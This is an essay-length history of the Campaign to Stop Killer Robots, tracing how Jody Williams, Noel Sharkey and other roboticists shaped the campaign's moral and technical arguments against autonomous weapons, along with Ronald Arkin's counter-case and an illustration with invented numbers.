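# Jody Williams, Noel Sharkey and the roboticists in the campaign to ban killer robots

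## How Williams and the robotics researchers came to the same campaign

Jody Williams and Noel Sharkey were two of the most visible figures in the early years of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that has sought a treaty against autonomous weapons since 2012. Williams is an American campaigner who shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize for her work against landmines. Sharkey is a roboticist at the University of Sheffield and a founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a small group of academics. The two arrived at the same demand separately, and Human Rights Watch, a large organisation, connected her circle with his.

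An autonomous weapon, or "killer robot", is a weapon that, once activated by a person, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A remotely piloted drone such as the American Predator is not autonomous, because a human "in the loop", who may be thousands of miles away, watches the camera feed and decides on each missile. In an intermediate arrangement, a human "on the loop" can override a weapon that otherwise picks its target and fires by itself. The boundaries are unclear in practice. Topol (2016), in *How To Save Mankind From A New Breed Of Killer Robots*, pointed out that air-defence systems such as the Patriot can already engage incoming fire without human intervention, and that Israel's Harpy hunts for enemy radars and dives into them. Campaigners told her that they objected to offensive systems, partly because those might target people, but not to defensive ones.

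### The landmine precedent

A Vietnam veterans' foundation and a German relief organisation asked Williams to build a political movement against landmines. She told Adam Smith in the Nobel Prize podcast *Jody Williams* (2014) that she thought about it for 37 seconds before agreeing. The resulting coalition, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, grew to more than 1,000 organisations in more than sixty countries, with Williams as chief strategist and spokesperson, according to the Nobel Prize website's biography, *Jody Williams*.

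An attempt to ban landmines through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the United Nations treaty under which states restrict particular arms, failed. The CCW works by consensus, so one unwilling state can block everything. Canada then took up the cause. At a conference in Ottawa in 1996, its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged the governments present to negotiate a complete ban within a year and come back to sign it, as the Canadian Museum for Human Rights' *Jody Williams and the campaign to ban landmines* recounts. They agreed on a text in Oslo in September 1997 and signed it in Ottawa that December. By 2016 the treaty had 162 members, but the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel had not joined.

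Williams and several of the same colleagues repeated this approach with cluster munitions. After the CCW failed, willing governments made a treaty elsewhere. So by 2010 she knew how to get a weapons ban without the consent of the major military powers, and she knew the people who could run such a campaign. They included Mary Wareham, who had worked with her on landmines, and Steve Goose, the head of the arms division at Human Rights Watch, whom Williams had met through the landmine campaign and later married.

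### Four academics in Sheffield

Sharkey had never done any activism. He had held posts in artificial intelligence and robotics at Yale, Stanford, Essex, Exeter and Sheffield, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Noel Sharkey*. In 2007 a journalist at a press conference asked him about military robots, and he knew nothing about them. He told Topol that he meant to take a quick look online that night but ended up reading military planning documents for half a year. He published a warning in *The Guardian* that year, called for international regulation and began to give talks, but little happened.

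Three other academics had written papers with overlapping concerns: Jürgen Altmann, a physicist at Dortmund; Peter Asaro, of The New School in New York; and Robert Sparrow, who worked at a bioethics centre at Monash University in Australia. In *Armed military robots* (Altmann, Asaro and colleagues, 2013), they and Sharkey recall that they read one another's work and met in Sheffield in September 2009, one of them remotely. American military roadmaps had included autonomous weapons since the early 2000s, and governments had not discussed the ethical or humanitarian issues internationally. The four founded ICRAC to start that discussion.

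ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009), a single sentence with five bullet points, called for urgent discussion of an arms control regime for military robots. The founders wanted governments to consider prohibiting the development, deployment and use of armed autonomous systems, and added that "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people". They also listed for discussion whether robots make it easier to start wars, limits on the range and armament of remotely operated machines, a ban on nuclear weapons on unmanned systems, and a ban on robot weapons in space. The proposals therefore covered ordinary drones as well as autonomous weapons, and strictly speaking the founders asked governments only to discuss them.

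The group went further in the autumn of 2010, at a workshop in Berlin with a larger and more mixed set of experts. A majority there endorsed a statement that an arms control regime should prohibit autonomous weapons. They held it unacceptable for machines to "control, determine, or decide upon" the use of force, and wanted at least one person to be personally and legally accountable for every such decision. Besides killing, the principle covered force that injures or incapacitates, the opening of combat between military units and the decision to go to war. The signatories allowed some exceptions, where automation was long customary or where people needed protection from an immediate threat, and they left the exact definitions to treaty negotiators. They also proposed limits on the range, payload, endurance and number of remotely operated weapons, and a minimum size for them.

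Twenty-one people signed the text, which ICRAC prefaced with a note that participants had differed over its details and over "the underlying questions of ethics, policy, and political strategy", and that some could not vote because of their institutional affiliations. The note does not identify the dissenters or their objections, but a later paper by two of the signatories gives some idea of how far views on strategy could diverge from a popular campaign for a treaty. In the 2013 paper, which Altmann and colleagues summarise, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen argued that a blanket ban faced serious problems because autonomy is hard to define and a robot's capacities are hard to verify. They suggested that the American president begin with an executive order limiting his own country's weapons.

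### "Borderless Battlefield"

Williams came to the subject through the law on killing. In 2010 she was researching American drone strikes for an article in the *International Journal of Intelligence Ethics*, published the next spring as *Borderless Battlefield* (Williams, 2011). The article opens with *The Terminator* but is mostly about the CIA. It cites a count of 222 reported strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and January 2011, more than half of them in 2010, and an estimate that 21 per cent of the dead were not militants.

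Her legal argument relies heavily on Mary Ellen O'Connell, a Notre Dame law professor who held that CIA drone operators are unlawful combatants and that self-defence gives no right to use military force against a suspect far from any battlefield. She also cites a warning from Philip Alston, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, that chaos would result if other states adopted the American justification. Her main source on the industry and the spread of drones abroad is P. W. Singer, a Brookings Institution specialist on robotic warfare.

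Williams gives autonomous weapons their own section only near the end. She connects them to drones through accountability and distance from the victim. Officials already kept secret whom drones targeted and why, and the operator fired from another continent, but a court could in theory try that operator. Williams asks whether anyone would haul a robot before a military tribunal if there were no operator. She adds that an arms race has begun and that manufacturers are driving it. Edward Barrett, an ethicist at the US Naval Academy, had told Congress that unmanned systems might tempt states into unnecessary wars, and concluded that the people who make national security decisions needed better information and closer monitoring. Williams thinks this remedy is far too weak for fully autonomous weapons: "Such weapons should be banned outright." For drones, she asks instead for disclosure, public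 debate and respect for existing law.

Williams devotes only a few sentences of the article to the call for a ban, and she says very little about what robots can or cannot perceive, which was the roboticists' area of expertise. The body of the article names neither Sharkey nor ICRAC. One of the 92 endnotes cites Sharkey's June 2009 newspaper piece "March of the Killer Robots", but only to support a forecast of spending on drones. So she had come across his writing by early 2011. It is impossible to tell whether it influenced her more than the endnote suggests, and nothing in the article indicates that she knew of the Berlin statement, whose signatories had asked for the same prohibition a few months before.

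### Why the experts needed Human Rights Watch

By the spring of 2011 a group of specialists and a Nobel laureate had both called for a ban, but there was still no campaign. In *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda* (2011), the political scientist Charli Carpenter compared landmines and blinding lasers, against which international norms existed, with depleted uranium and autonomous weapons, which campaigners had largely neglected. She concluded that governments and the people who first raise an alarm matter less than one would expect, and that much depends on whether the best-connected organisations in the field take up the issue. For weapons, those were Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross. Once one of them commits, others follow, and until then the cause tends to stay on the margins.

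In ICRAC's first years, its members gave speeches and wrote opinion pieces, but Sharkey told Topol that "we could not have the international discussion going at all."

Wareham and Williams give separate accounts of how Human Rights Watch changed its mind. Wareham, by then the advocacy director of its arms division, told the writers' group Collective 20 that autonomous weapons had been on the division's list of concerns for years, but that it lacked the time and money to work on them. In 2011 she and her colleagues watched developments "with growing horror" and realised they had to act, and in 2012 she moved from New Zealand to the United States. In Williams's more personal account, she was horrified by her research, walked into her kitchen and told Goose that killer robots scared her more than nuclear weapons. She told Smith that she then convinced Goose that they should bring together organisations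 they knew from earlier campaigns and form a steering committee.

Both accounts can be true, though Wareham's makes Williams less decisive. If the subject was already on the list, Williams had less persuading to do. Wareham does call her "a key proponent of the campaign". Williams could also get a hearing from the man who ran the arms division, which Sharkey could not have gained by giving lectures.

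That detail fits a rival theory from Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen (2019), who think, in *Targeting Lethal Weapons*, that Carpenter gives the big organisations too much credit. They note that killer robots were a poor choice of cause on the usual criteria, because the weapons had no victims to show the public, no government had offered to lead, and other disarmament campaigns were already using up attention and staff. In their account, a small set of professionals moves from one campaign to the next, and a new one starts when those people have time for it and want to get to an issue first.

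The early history gives this theory some support. Richard Moyes, a veteran of the landmine and cluster munition bans who went on to help run Article 36, a small British organisation, approached ICRAC before Human Rights Watch did. Article 36 publicly called for a ban in April 2012. Wareham's remark about time and money also fits. Neither she nor Williams offers any evidence for the less flattering part of the theory, that careers and rivalry drive the choice of cause, though participants would be unlikely to volunteer it. Williams gives nearly the opposite explanation, that the coalition came together easily because nobody was campaigning on the issue yet and so no organisation had an established role to lose.

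Still, Carpenter seems right about what happened next. The old network first spread the idea, and Human Rights Watch's name then brought in other organisations. She reported in World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy* that nine well-known organisations had joined a steering committee within a month of Human Rights Watch publishing its own call for a ban.

### New York and "Losing Humanity"

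Human Rights Watch contacted ICRAC in February 2012 to discuss how the group's concerns related to the laws of war. That year Wareham also visited Sharkey at his home in Sheffield, where they talked for four hours about ICRAC and the campaign her organisation was planning. This is the best-documented link between Williams's colleagues and the roboticists. No first-hand account of how Williams and Sharkey first met has turned up. Williams does not mention Sharkey when she tells Smith how the campaign began, and Altmann and colleagues do not name her in their account.

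In October 2012 Human Rights Watch met in New York with ICRAC, Article 36, the Dutch peace group IKV Pax Christi, the scientists' organisation Pugwash and the Nobel Women's Initiative, a group of women peace laureates that Williams chaired. (Stop Killer Robots' *The story so far* puts the number of organisations at seven, one more than the founders name.) They agreed to form a coalition and seek a treaty that would ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons before any army had them. Williams and Sharkey may have met there, if not earlier, but both accounts list only the organisations, not the people who attended.

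The agreed demand was narrower than either side's starting position. It left out ICRAC's proposals on space weapons, nuclear-armed robots and the range of remotely piloted aircraft, as well as Williams's complaint about the CIA.

In November 2012, five months before the coalition's public launch, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published "Losing Humanity: The Case Against Killer Robots", a 49-page report calling for a pre-emptive ban. On the blog Duck of Minerva, Carpenter called it a watershed the same day, partly because of Human Rights Watch's standing and partly because of the report's framing. Earlier critics had conflated autonomous weapons with drones and offered a jumble of objections. "Losing Humanity" separated weapons with a human in, on and out of the loop, focused on the last kind, and based its case on the protection of civilians,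 which militaries and humanitarian lawyers already took seriously.

A reader objected in the comments that this was a weak foundation. The law does not require armies to minimise civilian deaths, only to avoid harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and a good enough machine, or one used under tight restrictions, might do less harm than the alternatives. He argued that a movement based on what robots cannot do would get stuck in arguments about the limits of AI and end up with codes of conduct. He preferred to start from a human right not to be killed on a machine's decision. Carpenter replied that experienced campaigners use whichever argument is most likely to persuade their audience, and that in any case Human Rights Watch's mandate tied it to human rights and humanitarian law.

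Within days the US Department of Defense issued a directive on autonomy in weapons, the first such policy from any government. Wareham later interpreted it as a policy that limited use but allowed development to proceed. On 20 November Williams appeared with Goose on the American news programme Democracy Now! (2012) and began by telling viewers that killer robots were different from drones because the robots had "no man in the loop".

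## How the campaign divided the speaking between Williams and the experts

By the public launch in London, on 23 April 2013, the coalition had settled who would talk to reporters about what. The press release for that day, Mines Action Canada's *Non-governmental organizations convene to launch Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013), includes a list of nine people available for interview. Five were principal spokespersons: Williams, Sharkey, Goose, Wareham and Thomas Nash, the director of Article 36. The campaign offered Williams on why civil society was coming together to seek a ban, and Sharkey on the technology it wanted to prohibit "and its ethical implications". (An advisory for the news conference, Article 36's *Campaign to Ban Killer Robots Launch in London, 23 April 2013* (2013), offered him on the technology alone.)

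The campaign listed the other four under the heading "Technical Experts", a loose label. They were Altmann and Asaro of ICRAC, Moyes of Article 36 and Bonnie Docherty, the Human Rights Watch lawyer behind "Losing Humanity". The campaign suggested that reporters ask Altmann, the physicist, about German policy.

Besides advising the campaign, ICRAC had a seat on the steering committee, the campaign's main decision-making body, as did Williams's Nobel Women's Initiative. The other seven members were Human Rights Watch, Article 36, Pugwash, IKV Pax Christi, Mines Action Canada, the Association for Aid and Relief Japan and the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom.

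The release quotes Williams making a moral argument and Sharkey making a military one. Williams said that letting machines make life-or-death decisions on the battlefield "crosses a fundamental moral line". If she is right, that holds however well the machines work. Sharkey first told readers that these were computer-directed weapons, not self-willed Terminators. He then called it "a grave military error" to use them against an enemy who adapts, in surroundings nobody has planned for, because opponents can hack, jam, spoof or fool them. His argument doesn't mention civilians and might persuade a general, but it is more vulnerable than hers because better engineering could weaken it.

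### The launch in London

The release announced speakers for 22 to 24 April, but Article 36, which organised the events, describes only the first two days in *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London* (2013). On the 22nd, about 65 campaigners from 30 organisations met at Amnesty International's building. The agenda, reproduced in Wareham's *Report of the NGO Conference on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013), gave each opening speaker a question. Williams was to answer "Why a Campaign to Stop Killer Robots?" and Sharkey "What are Fully Autonomous Weapons?", while Goose was to explain why the ban should be pre-emptive and how to get it.

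Williams reminded the audience that the landmine campaign had held its first conference in London twenty years before. People had told her then that a ban was impossible, and now they told her that killer robots were inevitable. She replied that they were inevitable "only if we sit back and do nothing". She also hoped that the campaign would start a wider argument about war and the money that goes to the arms industry.

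Sharkey said that years of talking to the media had mostly felt like "shouting down a wind tunnel". He gave six reasons for concern:

- Robots cannot reliably tell a soldier from a civilian.
- They cannot weigh civilian harm against military advantage.
- Nobody knows who would answer for what they do, and commanders had told him that they did not want to be the ones.
- Rich countries might come to think of war as bloodless.
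- An arms race would follow.
- Swarms running secret programs would interact in ways that nobody could predict, and might start a conflict by accident.

Sharkey did not stick to the technology even when it was his topic on the agenda. About half of his remarks were about robotics and the rest were about law and politics. He closed by calling the situation "morally outrageous".

The organisers also had people other than Williams speak on ethics. She led none of the workshops that followed. Sharkey and Moyes led the technical session, and Asaro led the moral one with Miriam Struyk of IKV Pax Christi. Asaro, a philosopher who had also worked in AI, reported back that the campaign would do better to argue from the right to life than to dispute whether robots might save more civilians. Goose had already told the opening session that the moral argument, which he connected with the "ugh" factor,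 would "carry the day". He put the technical problems further down his list, which suggests that he saw the roboticists' evidence as support for a case that Williams could make without it.

The next morning Williams, Sharkey and Goose gave a news conference at the Frontline Club, chaired by Nash. At lunchtime they went to Parliament Square, where a talking robot named David Wreckham handed out bumper stickers and British organisations delivered a letter to the prime minister, David Cameron. *Killer Robots in the Cross-hairs of New NGO Campaign* (Fortune, 2013) describes a "ponytailed professor of robotics" and a Nobel laureate beside the robot, and quotes the professor as saying, "Delegating the decision to kill to robots is morally wrong." Asaro photographed the two of them at the launch, and Robohub published the picture in *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013).

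That afternoon the campaigners briefed members of Parliament. Lord West, a retired admiral, called the idea of artificial intelligence choosing targets and delivering weapons "quite abhorrent" and said he wanted it made illegal worldwide. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Campaign launch in London*, the Ministry of Defence told reporters that it had no plans to replace skilled personnel with fully autonomous systems and that a human operator oversees even the navy's automatic missile defences.

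### Other shared platforms

Apart from the launch, Williams and Sharkey appeared together less often than one might expect. When Williams appeared on Democracy Now! with Goose, she only cited Sharkey, as a roboticist who thought it ridiculous to trust robots with such decisions, according to Truthout's transcript.

The BBC feature of early 2013 is a less certain case. According to the campaign's web page about it, the reporter, Jonathan Marcus, interviewed Ronald Arkin, Sharkey and Williams. But BBC News' *Robot warriors* quotes Williams, Arkin, P. W. Singer and another roboticist, Henrik Christensen, and not Sharkey. Sharkey (2013) discusses the piece in a post on ICRAC's website, also titled *Robot warriors*, without mentioning an interview. Marcus may have spoken to him and left him out, but at most he interviewed Sharkey and Williams separately.

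Sharkey's absence mattered because Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made an empirical argument. Arkin had proposed an "ethical governor", software that would keep a weapon within the laws of war with no human pulling the trigger. He told the BBC that human soldiers commit atrocities, and that banning such robots without finding out whether they would kill fewer civilians does a disservice to the people soldiers slaughter. The BBC's readers saw only Williams's reply, that she found the idea of machines set loose to kill human beings "repulsive". Her objection was moral and didn't answer Arkin's argument. Sharkey answered it on ICRAC's website, where he wrote that the US Army had paid for the project, that it had ended in 2009 without getting past the design stage, and that there had been no results since. He also defended Williams's choice of the words "killer robots",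 which some bloggers had called scaremongering.

Williams and Sharkey divided the speaking almost exactly as they had at the launch when they sat on the same panel at the United Nations in New York on 21 October 2013. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' flyer, *Civil society views on fully autonomous weapons* (2013), listed them with Moyes, and Wareham chaired. Williams asked the diplomats, "Do we really want to go there?" Sharkey described existing weapons that he regarded as precursors and presented a statement signed by 272 scientists, according to the campaign.

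A year later, Williams was appearing with other speakers in Sharkey's place. On 20 October 2014 Asaro led a discussion with Williams and Wareham at The New School about using the media in disarmament campaigns. That same month Williams spoke with Struyk and Ryan Gariepy, the chief technology officer of Clearpath Robotics, at a UN event sponsored by Croatia (CNAS, *UN Side Meeting in New York on Autonomous Weapons*, 2014). Motherboard's 2015 film *Inhuman Kind* featured her and the physicist Max Tegmark, and its publicity does not mention Sharkey. The campaign billed Williams and Sharkey together again in Geneva in November 2017, and in August 2018 it put her on a programme there with Asaro and Amr Gaber of the Tech Workers Coalition.

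The campaign continued to pair a Nobel laureate with someone who understood the machines, even when it replaced Sharkey, the first and best known of these experts.

### Scientists' letters and a laureates' statement

The campaign also divided the work of collecting signatures between Williams and the experts. At the April 2013 conference, Wareham reported that Sharkey and ICRAC were coordinating a scientists' statement while Williams worked on a letter from Nobel peace laureates, so the two appeals were part of one plan from early on.

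ICRAC's appeal came out first. Sharkey (2013) announced on 16 October, in *Computing experts from 37 countries call for ban on killer robots*, that ICRAC had gathered 272 signatures from engineers, computer scientists, roboticists and people in related fields. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern machine learning, and James Hendler, who had sat on the US Air Force's science advisory board.

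*The Scientists' Call* (Sauer 2012) says there is no clear scientific evidence that robots have, or will have in the foreseeable future, the ability to identify targets accurately, understand a situation or judge proportionate force. Its signatories therefore "question whether" such weapons could meet the legal requirements. They do not say that a lawful killer robot is impossible, but they put the burden of proof on the people who want to build one. They add that complex algorithms from different countries could interact unpredictably and start or escalate a conflict. Their closing statement, that decisions about violent force "must not be delegated to machines", requires no expertise in computing.

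The laureates' statement followed on 12 May 2014, the day before governments opened their first talks on the subject in Geneva. Williams delivered it there, and her Nobel Women's Initiative announced it. Scoop's *Time for international action on killer robots* (2014) lists 14 individual laureates and six organisations behind it. They called developing such weapons "unconscionable" and warned of an arms race, easier decisions to go to war and a heavier burden on civilians.

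The signatories included prominent figures such as Desmond Tutu, Lech Walesa and F. W. de Klerk, but not all of them were independent of the campaign. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Nobel laureates call for killer robots ban* (2014) shows that seven of the individuals, including Williams, belonged to the Nobel Women's Initiative. Pugwash, which signed as an organisation, had a place on the campaign's steering committee, and Williams's old landmine coalition also signed. ICRAC had also recruited some signatories from its own circle, but its 272 signatories in 37 countries were a broader group.

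A much larger letter came from outside the coalition. The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark helped to found, hosted it, and the letter's backers released it at an AI conference in Buenos Aires on 28 July 2015. By January 2016, 3,037 AI and robotics researchers and more than 17,000 other people had signed, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015).

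The argument in the 2015 letter differed from ICRAC's. The 2013 signatories had doubted that the machines could do the job lawfully. The 2015 signatories warned that armies could deploy them "within years, not decades", and that they would then become cheap enough for terrorists and dictators to buy. The two positions are compatible, since armies can use weapons that are unlawful. The 2015 signatories also sought a narrower ban, covering only offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

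In April 2016 Williams told Mitra (2016), in *'Machines can't make life & death decisions'*, that 3,100 people in the AI community had signed a letter calling for a ban. She had just said that she could not comprehend how anybody could work on such machines and feel good about it, and she offered the signatures as evidence that the scientists felt the same, rather than to settle a technical point. She called the signatories "a big percentage" of the field but gave no figures to support this, and the number of signatures cannot show what people who didn't sign think.

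Williams did rely on technical experts elsewhere in the interview. When discussing whether anyone could predict how two hostile swarms would behave, she cited a man from the AI community who had led the drive for signatures. He said that people who claimed any predictability did not know what they were talking about. She did not name him, but he could have been Sharkey, who coordinated the 2013 call, or one of the people behind the 2015 letter. She also said that the campaign used to say killer robots were a couple of decades away, until roboticists told them "you are crazy".

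### Liz O'Sullivan and the tech workers

Most of the campaign's experts in 2013 were professors, but by 2019 they also included people who had quit jobs in commercial AI. One of them, Liz O'Sullivan, had spent two years at Clarifai, a computer vision company, where her team collected and labelled the images used to train its models. She told Angwin (2021) that the models failed in ways no human would foresee, such as mistaking a baby for a bicycle, and that the developers could not explain why.

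Some of O'Sullivan's colleagues at Clarifai then moved into a room with a blocked window and cameras in the ceiling. Their project turned out to be Maven, a military contract involving drone photography of the Middle East. O'Sullivan wrote an open letter asking Clarifai's chief executive to sign a Future of Life Institute pledge against autonomous weapons. The company refused, and she resigned in 2019. She began working with the campaign and joined Asaro and Sharkey in ICRAC. She could testify from experience about how vision models go wrong, but her knowledge of Maven was second-hand because she hadn't worked in that room.

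On 21 October 2019 O'Sullivan and Williams appeared together at the campaign's first news conference at UN headquarters in New York, and then at an event for diplomats. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' flyer for the event, *The urgent need for a treaty to retain meaningful human control* (2019), had billed Williams with Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The campaign's later account, *High-level concerns on killer robots at UN* (2019), lists O'Sullivan among the speakers but not Bengio.

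In the Associated Press report, which Navy Times carried, Williams said that the weapons were crossing "a moral and ethical Rubicon" and that a machine "is not a moral anything". O'Sullivan said that nothing stopped a country or any other group from building a crude version immediately: "They might not be safe, but they certainly do exist." The AP mentioned her resignation and her job at a surveillance watchdog, but not ICRAC. The UN's own record, UNifeed's *UN / KILLER ROBOTS* (2019), lists her as ICRAC's representative.

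The roles were the same as in April 2013, but the technical arguments had changed. Sharkey had talked then about jamming, spoofing and an enemy who adapts. O'Sullivan talked about training data. She said a weapon that learns from images will make more fatal mistakes with people its makers left out of the data, such as people of colour and people with disabilities. She also said it is hard for a technology company to turn down a ten-billion-dollar defence contract.

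## What the roboticists' evidence added to the moral argument

Williams's case against autonomous weapons starts from the principle that people must not give machines the power of life and death over other people. No engineer has to confirm that principle. In *Killer robots are not "inevitable"*, Williams (2015) compared the subject with nuclear weapons, and said she did not have to be a nuclear physicist to see why states must ban those. The rest of her argument depends on facts about machines, soldiers and courts, and the roboticists could help with that part.

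Williams holds that machines lack compassion. Soldiers often weigh other circumstances when they decide whether to kill, she told Democracy Now! in November 2012, and a robot very probably could not. She also holds that war without risk to soldiers is easier to start, and that the United States already goes to war too easily. Remotely piloted drones remove the same risk, so this argument applies to them too. *Killer Robots*, an essay she wrote for the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs* in or after 2019, has a version of the argument that is specific to autonomous weapons. Many drone pilots suffer from what they do and leave the job, and some speak out. One learned afterwards that he had taken part in strikes that killed 1,626 people. Autonomous drones would have no pilots who could quit or speak out.

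Williams's remaining claim is that nobody would be held responsible for the killing. She had raised this in "Borderless Battlefield", and in the Georgetown essay she lists who might be responsible: the manufacturer, the programmer, the commander who launched the weapon, or even the robot. If nobody can determine which of them it is, the victims are unlikely to get justice.

### Sharkey's technical claims

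In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, Sharkey (2012) argued that robots could not satisfy the rule of distinction, which requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians. Their cameras and infrared sensors might show that something is human, but little more, and could not reliably pick out a fighter who is wounded or surrendering. British teenagers were already evading surveillance cameras by wearing hoods.

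Sharkey thought better sensors would not be enough for robots to identify civilians. A computer follows a procedure written out in full detail, like a knitting pattern, and the laws of war don't define a civilian in a way a programmer could use. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian only as a person who is not a combatant. Robots also lack the common sense to work out what is happening around them. Sharkey gave the example of the Israeli Harpy, which checks a radar signal against a database but can't tell whether the radar is on an anti-aircraft station or the roof of a school.

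Sharkey thought that machines might manage limited discrimination, in narrow circumstances, within fifty years. He suspected that human-level discrimination might be computationally intractable, though he conceded in a footnote that an unforeseen breakthrough could change his mind.

Sharkey divided proportionality, the rule against excessive civilian harm, into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the munition that does the least damage, and the US military already had software for this, called "bugsplat". If 200 children are in a school near the target, such software might reduce the deaths to 50. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all, which means weighing those 50 deaths against a military advantage. Sharkey considered this a qualitative judgement that only an accountable commander should make.

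Marco Sassòli, a professor of international law in Geneva, disagreed in part. He spoke at a March 2014 meeting held by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, which is unrelated to ICRAC). In his summary for the ICRC's report on the meeting, *Autonomous weapon systems* (2014), he says that proportionality should be as objective as possible and that he could imagine a formula for the risk to civilians. But he worried about calculating the military advantage that must be weighed against that risk. It changes constantly with the commander's plans and the course of the fighting, so a machine left alone for long would be using old information. Although Sassòli saw many advantages in autonomous weapons, he called this the most serious legal argument against leaving them fully autonomous for long periods.

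Sharkey's third objection in 2012 was about accountability, and his list of possible culprits was much like Williams's. He added that someone could always claim the device had been damaged or tampered with. Two law professors, Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, had replied that prosecuting individuals is only one way to enforce the laws of war, and that insisting on it might block machines that would reduce civilian harm. Sharkey answered that using a weapon without a clear chain of accountability is not a moral option.

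The 2012 paper has little about hacking or jamming, which Sharkey brought up for the London launch. At the 2014 meeting he added coding errors and infiltration of the supply chain to the things that make computers unpredictable, and said that nobody can test a system for circumstances that nobody has anticipated. A person in the loop can at least notice that the weapon is behaving strangely. He therefore ranked weapons by how much control a person keeps:

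1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program lists targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. A program selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto it.
5. A program selects the target and attacks without human involvement.

Sharkey accepted levels 1 and 2 if the person could consider the decision properly, and level 3 if there was enough time to deliberate. He rejected levels 4 and 5.

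### The ice cream and the rifle

The Democracy Now! broadcast of 20 November 2012 shows how Williams used this work. The presenter, Amy Goodman, played a clip in which Sharkey said that nothing in artificial intelligence or robotics could discriminate between a combatant and a civilian. He said it would be impossible to tell "a little girl pointing an ice cream at a robot" from someone pointing a rifle at it.

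Later Goodman played a clip of Tom Standage, the digital editor of *The Economist*, who said that programmers could build robot soldiers that would not rape, burn down villages or get carried away by anger. When she asked Williams to respond, Williams first cited Sharkey's dismissal of the idea and said that, by his account, the machine gives only a yes or no. She then discussed compassion and how easily countries go to war.

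Standage was talking about motives and Sharkey about perception, so Williams's answer needed to explain that a robot can't obey an instruction to spare civilians unless it can recognise them. With that step, it was a good reply to anyone proposing to use the robots of 2012, but she left it out and relied mostly on Sharkey's authority. Goose came closer later in the programme, when he explained that the software would have to tell combatants from civilians on a murky battlefield. This argument still doesn't address Standage's own examples, such as rape, because a robot doesn't need good perception to refrain from it.

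In the Georgetown essay Williams makes the technical points herself. She defines proportionality and distinction, says that machines would struggle with unexpected changes in battle, and warns of spoofing, hacking and unpredictable clashes between swarms, as Sharkey had at the London launch. But she does not name him, and Human Rights Watch had also made the legal points, so the resemblance doesn't show that she took them from him. She also raises bias in facial recognition, which he did not mention in 2012.

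### Arkin's case for the robots

Ronald Arkin, the Georgia Tech roboticist whom the BBC had set against Williams in 2013, gave a fuller version of his argument at the 2014 ICRC meeting. He began with the atrocities that human soldiers commit because of revenge, frustration, poor training, unclear orders and sometimes pleasure, and he called being human "the weakest point in the kill chain".

A robot has no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target. It may eventually have better sensors than any soldier, and it has no fear or anger. It also need not share the human tendency, under stress, to fit new information to existing expectations. Arkin said this tendency was believed to have led the warship USS *Vincennes* to shoot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Robots working alongside soldiers could also report the abuses they recorded. If such machines obeyed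 the laws of war better than people do, Arkin argued, they would save civilian lives, and there might be a moral duty to use them. He thought Human Rights Watch was contradicting itself, because it had asserted a similar duty to use precision-guided munitions in cities.

Arkin hedged all this more than his critics tended to admit. He had tested his prototype only in simulation. He expected success "not soon and not easily", and only in narrow situations with soldiers nearby. He supported a moratorium and said he was not averse to a ban, although he thought a ban premature and probably unenforceable. So he and Sharkey agreed that the machines of their day were unfit for the job, but disagreed about whether to ban the weapons before finding out if better ones were possible.

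Sharkey's 2012 reply to Arkin was partly about engineering. Arkin's "ethical governor" had no sensors of its own and could not tell a grandmother in a wheelchair from a tank. It depended on information from other systems that nobody had built yet.

The other part was about language. Arkin had proposed giving robots a kind of guilt, which Sharkey reproduced as a rule:

$$\text{if } V_{\text{guilt}} > Max_{\text{guilt}}, \text{ then } P_{l\text{-ethical}} = \varnothing$$

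$V_{\text{guilt}}$ is a single number that goes up each time people tell the system about an ethical violation. Once the number passes a threshold, the machine is no longer permitted to take any lethal action and stops firing. Sharkey said that "weapons disabler" would be a more honest name. He compared the mechanism to a thermostat that a court forces on a care home owner who has been freezing the residents to save money, and nobody would call that thermostat ethical.

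I'd grant Sharkey the point about words, but the thermostat does keep the residents warm.

Objecting to the human vocabulary in Arkin's claim does not refute it, because the claim can be restated without those words: commanders might harm fewer civilians by using robots than by sending soldiers. The engineering objection is stronger, but it is based on the technology of 2012.

James Beldon, a Royal Air Force officer, pressed this point in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2015), writing that the position of Sharkey and other opponents "reflects technology as it is now". In a 2022 introduction to the essay, he cited Russian war crimes in Ukraine as proof of how badly humans comply with the law. That example partly works against him, because he also blamed people throughout the Russian military and political command. A robot without anger would not prevent an atrocity that its commanders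 wanted, and it would replace the soldier who might have refused.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Sharkey's point about distinction becomes clearer with some arithmetic. The figures here are invented for illustration and do not describe any real weapon. Suppose that 100 of the 100,000 people in a city are combatants. A system detects 99 per cent of the combatants and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the civilians, so it flags 99 combatants and 999 civilians. The share of civilians among the people it flags is

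$$\frac{999}{999+99} \approx 91\%$$

The system looks accurate, but civilians outnumber combatants by 999 to one, so even a low rate of false alarms swamps the correct detections. Detecting every combatant would hardly change the result. Cutting the false alarms would, and so would moving the same system to a place with fewer civilians:

| Setting | False-alarm rate | Combatants flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilian share |
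|---|---|---|---|---|
| City, 100 combatants | 1% | 99 | 999 | 91% |
| City, 100 combatants | 0.01% | 99 | about 10 | 9% |
| Front line, 50,000 combatants | 1% | 49,500 | 500 | 1% |

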